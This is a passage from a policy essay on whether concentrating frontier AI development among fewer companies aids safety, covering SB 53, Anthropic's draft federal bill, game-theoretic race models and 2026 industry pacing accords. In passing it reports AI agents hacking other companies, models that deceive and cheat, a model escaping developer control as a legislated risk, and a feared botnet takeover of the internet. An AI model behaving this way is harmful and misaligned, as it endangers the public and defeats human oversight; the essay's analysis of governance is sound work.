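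Amodei answered this kind of criticism on X in August 2026. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one, and said that people in Silicon Valley underestimate how far fair institutions can spread power. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people", and compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

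His practical argument was that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He said that SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below a certain size. He also favours stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and a form of pacing that would restrain only the best models. Anthropic had praised the exemptions for start-ups when it endorsed SB 53.

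The American Conservative gave a historical example relevant to this defence. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, so an exemption for small firms doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless to competition. Competition law would determine whether pacing amounts to a cartel, but Amodei's claim about exemptions is easy to check against the law.

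### What SB 53 and similar laws cover

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. A "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The same organisation's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that state laws of this kind set the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

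Large frontier developers have to write a safety framework and publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. But every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to publish a transparency report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Transparency reports give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

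Anthropic's own proposal to Congress, published on June 10, 2026, combined a lower computing threshold with tests of company size, as Quartz (2026) reported.

| Rule | Computing power used to train the model | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | More than 10²⁶ operations | Any |
| SB 53, safety framework and risk assessments | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million |
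| Anthropic's June framework, mandatory testing | More than 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

Amodei was therefore wrong that SB 53 completely exempts every company below $500 million. A developer with $100 million in revenue and a very large model still has to publish a transparency report. But this is a fairly light duty, and his broader point holds for most small companies because they never reach the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Miller's ten-person start-up could not train such a model without unusually large investments.

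The rules are a heavier burden for mid-sized challengers. A model developer earning $600 million a year would have the same duties under SB 53 as Anthropic, which earns about a hundred times as much. The $5 million compliance programme would cost the smaller developer 0.8 percent of its revenue. That expense is a disadvantage, but it is small compared with the cost of training and hardly enough to keep the developer out of the market.

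CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that European thresholds are lower than American ones and that European regulators can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, so Amodei's defence is weaker in Europe. It is also weaker for the strongest open-weight developers. In the same August post, he supported a reported White House plan to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier, so a developer could face testing just when its free model became a serious competitor to Anthropic's paid one. There is a good safety reason for this testing, because the danger from a powerful model doesn't depend on its price, but it limits how much the rules would favour challengers.

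### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft is a better test of Amodei's argument than SB 53, because Anthropic wrote the draft and chose which institutions would have power.

Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could grant the request, according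 to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The court requirement fits Amodei's comparison with mob justice. A judge would hear both sides before the government could repeat something like the June order, at least under this law. But the process would favour the developer. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators who had examined the model.

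Those evaluators are the weakest part of the draft. In his June essay, Amodei wanted either a government agency to test models or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The draft would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, and the AI company could choose and pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. More competition among evaluators would make this worse, because an AI company could keep looking until it found a lenient one.

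The draft would also reduce the number of institutions that can act. It would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, although states could still legislate on child safety and civil rights. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the draft would make it harder for courts to restrict a dangerous model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft would leave regulation to a federal government that is comparatively friendly to the industry.

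Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the damage threshold by saying it came directly from California law. The numbers match, but *California SB 53* (2025) uses them to define the risks that developers have to assess, and it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, not an imminent one. The draft uses the same numbers to decide when a government may stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for disclosure can be far too high for intervention, because by the time 50 deaths are imminent it may be too late to act.

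The bill was weaker than the main alternative in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators, allow the government to write new standards and give it stronger emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

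Some critics also saw good reasons for Anthropic's caution. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Bullock's view that the bill was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they distrusted the president, who could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had already faced a Pentagon ban and the June order. The draft also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which earlier proposals did not.

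After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the parts on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He wrote that Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and was studying how to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. He also said the bill would not replace export controls. If so, a future president could still issue an order like the one in June without going to court first, and Anthropic would not get the protection it seems to want.

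The draft offers little support for Miller's charge that Anthropic wants rules too expensive for anyone else, because its evaluators could be inexpensive and the government would rarely be able to block a model. It fits a different kind of regulatory capture, in which the company writes rules that are easy on itself and hard for others to strengthen. This doesn't refute Amodei's principle that fair institutions disperse power, but the draft would have dispersed the government's power more than Anthropic's.

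### Whether rivals can check one another

People who trust competition will want more developers and will worry that rules drive them out. Others, who think rivals share too many interests, will care more about courts, licensed evaluators and state legislatures, and may accept fewer companies. Amodei mostly takes the second view. He writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that both need checks. Within companies, he points to arrangements such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

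Rivals sometimes check one another. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides in Massachusetts, and researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But nobody withdrew the model until the government acted. Competitors are also unlikely to object to policies that suit them all, such as lenient audits or weaker state laws.

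A record of serious incidents, including who exposed each one, would help settle the dispute. Adding developers would probably strengthen oversight if competitors regularly found and published one another's failures, but a sixth developer would add little if the information came mainly from employees, embedded evaluators and regulators. Government contracts would provide another test. If rivals usually take the work when one company refuses it on ethical grounds, competition offers no protection against a government looking for a willing supplier.

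The risk of a coup depends most on how far a company's unreleased models are ahead of its rivals', which the rivals can't easily measure. A company that is secretly a year ahead would look much like one that is a month ahead until it released or used its best models. Evaluators embedded at several companies could compare the companies' unreleased models and report the gap to governments without publishing the details.

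## The case that fewer developers can coordinate on safety

Competitors who rarely check one another might still agree to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult.

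The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company loses customers if it delays a release for more testing and its rivals don't. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 acknowledging that no laboratory can slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People who prefer a concentrated industry argue that this problem is easier to solve with three companies than with ten. Their case rests mostly on game theory, since nobody has yet seen a lasting agreement of this kind between AI developers.

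### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

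A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that they gain little by cutting safety.

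Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams reduces its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

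s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which n teams can each skimp on safety to improve their chance of building AI first. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Here µ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, and e is how much each team minds a rival winning. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so its own skimping is less likely to cause a disaster and it has less reason to be careful.

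In the other two cases, each team knows either its own capability or everyone's. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
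| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Hostility between developers matters about as much as how many there are. When µ is 2 and all capabilities are known, five bitter rivals have a 67 percent chance of disaster. Removing three of them reduces it to 42 percent, and halving the hostility among all five reduces it to 45 percent.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, every extra team adds danger. Today's developers are closest to this case, since public rankings show roughly where each of them stands. Extra teams add little danger when skill counts for a lot, enmity is low and teams know little about their rivals. In the last two rows, a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, takes full precautions even with eight competitors in the race, because µ/e is 8. If each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five makes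 the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

The teams would all be better off if they were more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2013 model, calculates a team's expected payoff as the expected level of safety times the average of what the team gets from winning and from losing. For five bitter rivals with full information and µ at 2, each team's expected payoff is about 0.07, but it would be 0.20 if all five chose complete safety. The teams choose only once, however, so nothing stops one of them from promising complete safety and then choosing less.

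### How many firms can keep an agreement

Companies that meet repeatedly can punish a broken promise. Suppose n equal firms share a profit of 1 in every period for as long as they all keep an agreement. If one breaks it, that firm takes the whole profit once, and then cooperation ends and nobody earns anything. The discount factor δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. Keeping the agreement is worth

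(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/[n(1 − δ)]

and breaking it is worth 1. So each firm prefers to keep the agreement when

1/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With more firms, each has a smaller share to lose by breaking the agreement and more to gain by taking the others' shares, so firms must care more about the future for cooperation to last. It is harsh to assume that nobody earns anything once cooperation ends, because AI companies made money before anyone proposed an agreement. If a firm still earns a fraction f of its former share after that point, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − f).

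| Firms | Lowest δ if firms earn nothing after a breach | Lowest δ if they still earn half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A "period" here is the time it takes the others to notice a breach and respond, so good monitoring can make up for a larger number of firms. Suppose a dollar a year from now is worth 80 cents to each firm, and firms earn nothing after a breach. If detection takes two years, δ is 0.64 and an agreement can hold between only two firms. It can hold among five if detection takes one year, nine if it takes six months and eighteen if it takes three months.

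Fewer firms are also easier to monitor. If companies inspect one another, three companies form three pairs and ten form 45, although a shared inspector would need to visit only ten companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that frontier training requires enormous, visible data centres, so international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The monitoring advantage would shrink if developers could train frontier models with much less computing power or across many small sites.

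Inspectors can see a data centre more easily than what a company's unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this problem with two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can hold each other to the pace of safety research by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. But if a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a cheater can build a lead before deploying.

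An example with invented figures shows how much this delay matters. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development, and the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the annual risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety is below 5 percent. Above 10 percent, they can sustain it however long the delay. At 6 percent, they can sustain it only if each firm sees the other's progress within about ten months, and at 8 percent, within about three and a half years.

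So even two companies will race if they think the danger is small. In the middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can get there by slowing down alone.

Monitoring could help companies coordinate on safety despite the 2013 result that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can use it to reward restraint. It would help if inspectors could confirm that a company was keeping its promises without revealing to rivals exactly how capable its AI systems were.

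*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't restart development once they stop. If they all see immediately when one stops, and all know that the others are rational, they stop by a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends from two firms to any number, since each firm that stops knows the rest will follow. The number of firms matters more when they don't fully trust each other to stop. In the two-firm model, a firm that has little confidence in its rival's rationality never stops, and disaster eventually follows. If, for example, each competitor independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of a firm's competitors are willing is 81 percent in an industry of three firms, 59 percent with six and 39 percent with ten.

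### Spending a lead on caution

A company that is far ahead can be careful without needing its rivals to agree to anything. In the 2013 model, when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The second team could then overtake it only by taking more risk than winning is worth. With µ at 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can usually be more careful in a smaller field.

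A leader would have to consider what happens once its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader could slow to a safe pace while the follower closes the gap. If the follower will keep racing anyway, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 for racing. Racing earns 1.5 percent more, so the leader races. If both will slow to a safe pace once they are level, the leader prefers to slow down immediately. A leader is therefore more willing to slow down when it expects an agreement once its rival catches up.

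A lead may also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a simulated race made riskier choices. The result comes from an exploratory analysis of a short game in which the risk fell only on the player who took it. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds of development, also places the risk on the developer who takes it. People might behave differently if their risky choices could ruin everyone.

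Current leads leave little time for caution, since the top closed models are nearly level and the best open-weight ones are only months behind. A lead of a few months would allow more testing before a release, but not the years of extra safety work that some people want.

Instead of slowing down, a company could quit the race and help the leader. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's promise in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI kept this promise, the number of developers would fall just when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to qualify.

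### Close rivals and a final prize

Two evenly matched companies can be more dangerous than a large field with a clear leader. When every company knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two affects the leader's choice of safety level. If e is 1 and two companies are 0.1 apart, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. In a field of ten whose leader is 0.8 ahead, the chance is 20 percent. A merger between the second- and third-place companies could therefore increase the risk if it produced a stronger challenger, even with one fewer competitor.

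*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race in which just two players endanger each other. The paper states that its main result should extend to more players, but leaves the formal treatment to later work. Reducing the field to two companies makes an agreement easier to reach, but this helps only if they reach one, since two companies can still race dangerously.

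A more serious problem is that the repeated game may end. If one company could win a permanent advantage, its rivals might never get the chance to punish it for breaking an agreement. Suppose a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents today, but there is a 20 percent chance that some company wins a permanent advantage before then. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is high enough for four firms to keep an agreement under the simplest condition. If the chance is 50 percent, the factor falls to about 0.48, and even two firms can't keep one. If everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so the threat of ending cooperation deters nobody in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

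Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reject the idea that AI development is a race with a finish line. They argue that competitors quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer advances, so a company that pushes ahead often speeds up its rivals as well.

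So far the evidence favours Lawfare's description, since leaders have repeatedly lost their advantage within months. The intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe could allow a leader to keep its advantage. Companies might then be most tempted to break an agreement just as AI became powerful enough to need one. Fear of a shared disaster could still restrain them, but a company that expects to control its AI safely may think the gains from winning outweigh the danger.

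### What later models say about numbers

The 2013 model includes no working agreements, so it offers no way to compare the value of an agreement with that of having fewer competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares the two directly. Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster work improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to accumulate safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

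| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. If only one of the three adopts the same restraint, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule achieves. Having fewer developers therefore helps in the model mainly if it makes a common rule possible.

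A laboratory ignores most of the harm it could do to the others, and it hopes to take the prize from them. Each additional rival strengthens both motives. Gan writes the least monthly reduction in risk for which a laboratory will accept a delay as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories this comes to 8.3 percent a month. The industry as a whole would accept a delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because some laboratory wins the prize however long they all take.

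The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent for three racing laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest so that these laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent. The model leaves out income from customers and fixes each laboratory's research share, so laboratories can't respond when a rival pulls ahead.

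The effect of extra competitors also depends on whether each one adds its own danger. In the main version of Gan's model, the total danger at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are. If every new laboratory adds its own danger, each may race less hard as the field grows beyond three, because its chance of winning shrinks. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five laboratories, because something can go wrong in more places.

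One of Gan's results supports openness. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without merging or signing an agreement. In reality, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Releasing a finished model's weights also discloses much less than publishing every discovery would, because it doesn't reveal the research that will produce the next model.

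Other recent models support the claim that competition can make AI more dangerous, but not that fewer firms are always better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the same resources are split among more firms. Consolidation can help in some circumstances, but so can binding commitments, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor.

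*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy AI too early to gain an advantage, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience, which leaves too few in the market. Premature deployment seems the more relevant danger for today's frontier models, which have much in common.

### One joint project

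The argument for fewer developers, taken to its limit, is an argument for a single developer. Armstrong and his co-authors thought encouraging groups to merge would be the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project to train one frontier model on the next generation of chips. If that worked, the partners would pay for larger models and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by becoming the only buyer of the best chips.

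Belfield compares this project to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and the United States has first use of the result. The partners control most of the chip supply chain, so they would have a clear lead over China and could use some of that time for testing. He expects such a project to be safer and less open to misuse than either private companies or an American national project. He also ranks it as the hardest of the three to bring about, and the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

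Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations. This would give the project at least a short monopoly, during which a pause of even a few months could be very valuable. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The plan's author prefers it only tentatively and has become more hesitant since first writing it.

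In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Davidson and Hadshar argue against centralisation but accept that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies. They doubt the reduction would be large, because teams within the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and a single project would lose these benefits.

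Combining Western computing power in a single project might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might centralise too, try harder to steal the model or blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. A large bureaucracy might also be slower than the companies it replaced. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

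In the 2013 model, a Western merger might do little to reduce the chance of disaster if enmity rises as a result. Suppose four Western teams and one Chinese team race with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, and all know one another's capabilities. The chance of disaster is 45 percent. If the four Western teams merge and nothing else changes, it falls to 23 percent. But if the race becomes a contest between two states and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 42 percent.

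Davidson and Hadshar's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have no commercial need to share its best systems. Its leaders could therefore keep exclusive access, which both writers describe elsewhere as one route to a coup. A government could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but a later government could reverse those policies. Their best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though they say this is very uncertain.

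Belfield answers that allies and companies would have to agree to the project and could leave if it behaved badly. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions and mostly consult the others. Their threat to leave would be strong while the project needed their money and chips, but much weaker once it had the only frontier AI and its data centres were in the United States.

Forethought also suggests keeping several projects but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This would provide something like Gan's common rule without putting all the computing power under one management. The central body could still abuse its power to refuse permission, but it would not own the models. It would also have to cover China, or at least ensure that a pause in the West did not give a Chinese developer the lead.

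## What the leading companies agreed in 2026, and what they did

In theory, a handful of rivals can keep an agreement to slow down if each can see what the others are doing. Events in 2026 partly tested this. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, four of the five leading American developers, had publicly supported pacing. By early December their companies had promised to let outsiders check their safety work, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some training on their own, but no two companies had announced an agreement to slow down.

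### From February to July

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Critics still held this against the company in November, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause but declined to stop alone, because that would only change which company led the field. According to Quartz, its conditions were that several well-funded laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that quietly carried on could inherit the lead.

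On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and said its agents had hacked at least one other company. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios.

Later that month, employees of the leading laboratories published their petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, along with chief scientists and co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted the means to slow down later, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything. Some critics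 wondered why the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

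He had seen little sense in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
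- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the evaluator step alone, but evaluators only add checks. The limits on pace all depended on somebody else agreeing.

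Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk and Hassabis expressed support, and Nadella welcomed pacing but asked for open models to thrive as well. In a longer statement, reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said that pacing meant progressing more slowly than OpenAI could, but not stopping. He said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He wanted to avoid both humanity losing control of AI and one company or country using it to dominate everyone else.

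In July, Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which lets US brokerages regulate themselves under federal oversight. Discussions among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google followed, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026). On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the talks had been under way for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown. Anthropic wanted a limited antitrust waiver for such coordination, but OpenAI thought a waiver was unnecessary.

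President Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Business Today reports that he also called the safety concerns a "hoax" and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts on social media. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead.

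China's reaction was hostile too. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance. China had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted to coordinate with it on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of chips. A Chinese developer would give up speed to rivals that already had far more computing power. The two governments did find a smaller project in a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) praises the White House's steps towards it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

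### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump now prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. These five companies train frontier models. The sixth executive was Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia. Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

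Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. Companies also have to ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
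- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

This structure resembles the one banks use, in which one department manages the risk, another checks that department, and auditors report to the board. Only the outside auditor is external to the company, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while one faced a much easier test. The companies' only joint task under the accord is to meet regularly to develop standards.

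None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models. The accord has no legal force and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, although the text leaves open the possibility that its measures could become law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

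### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and office space. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

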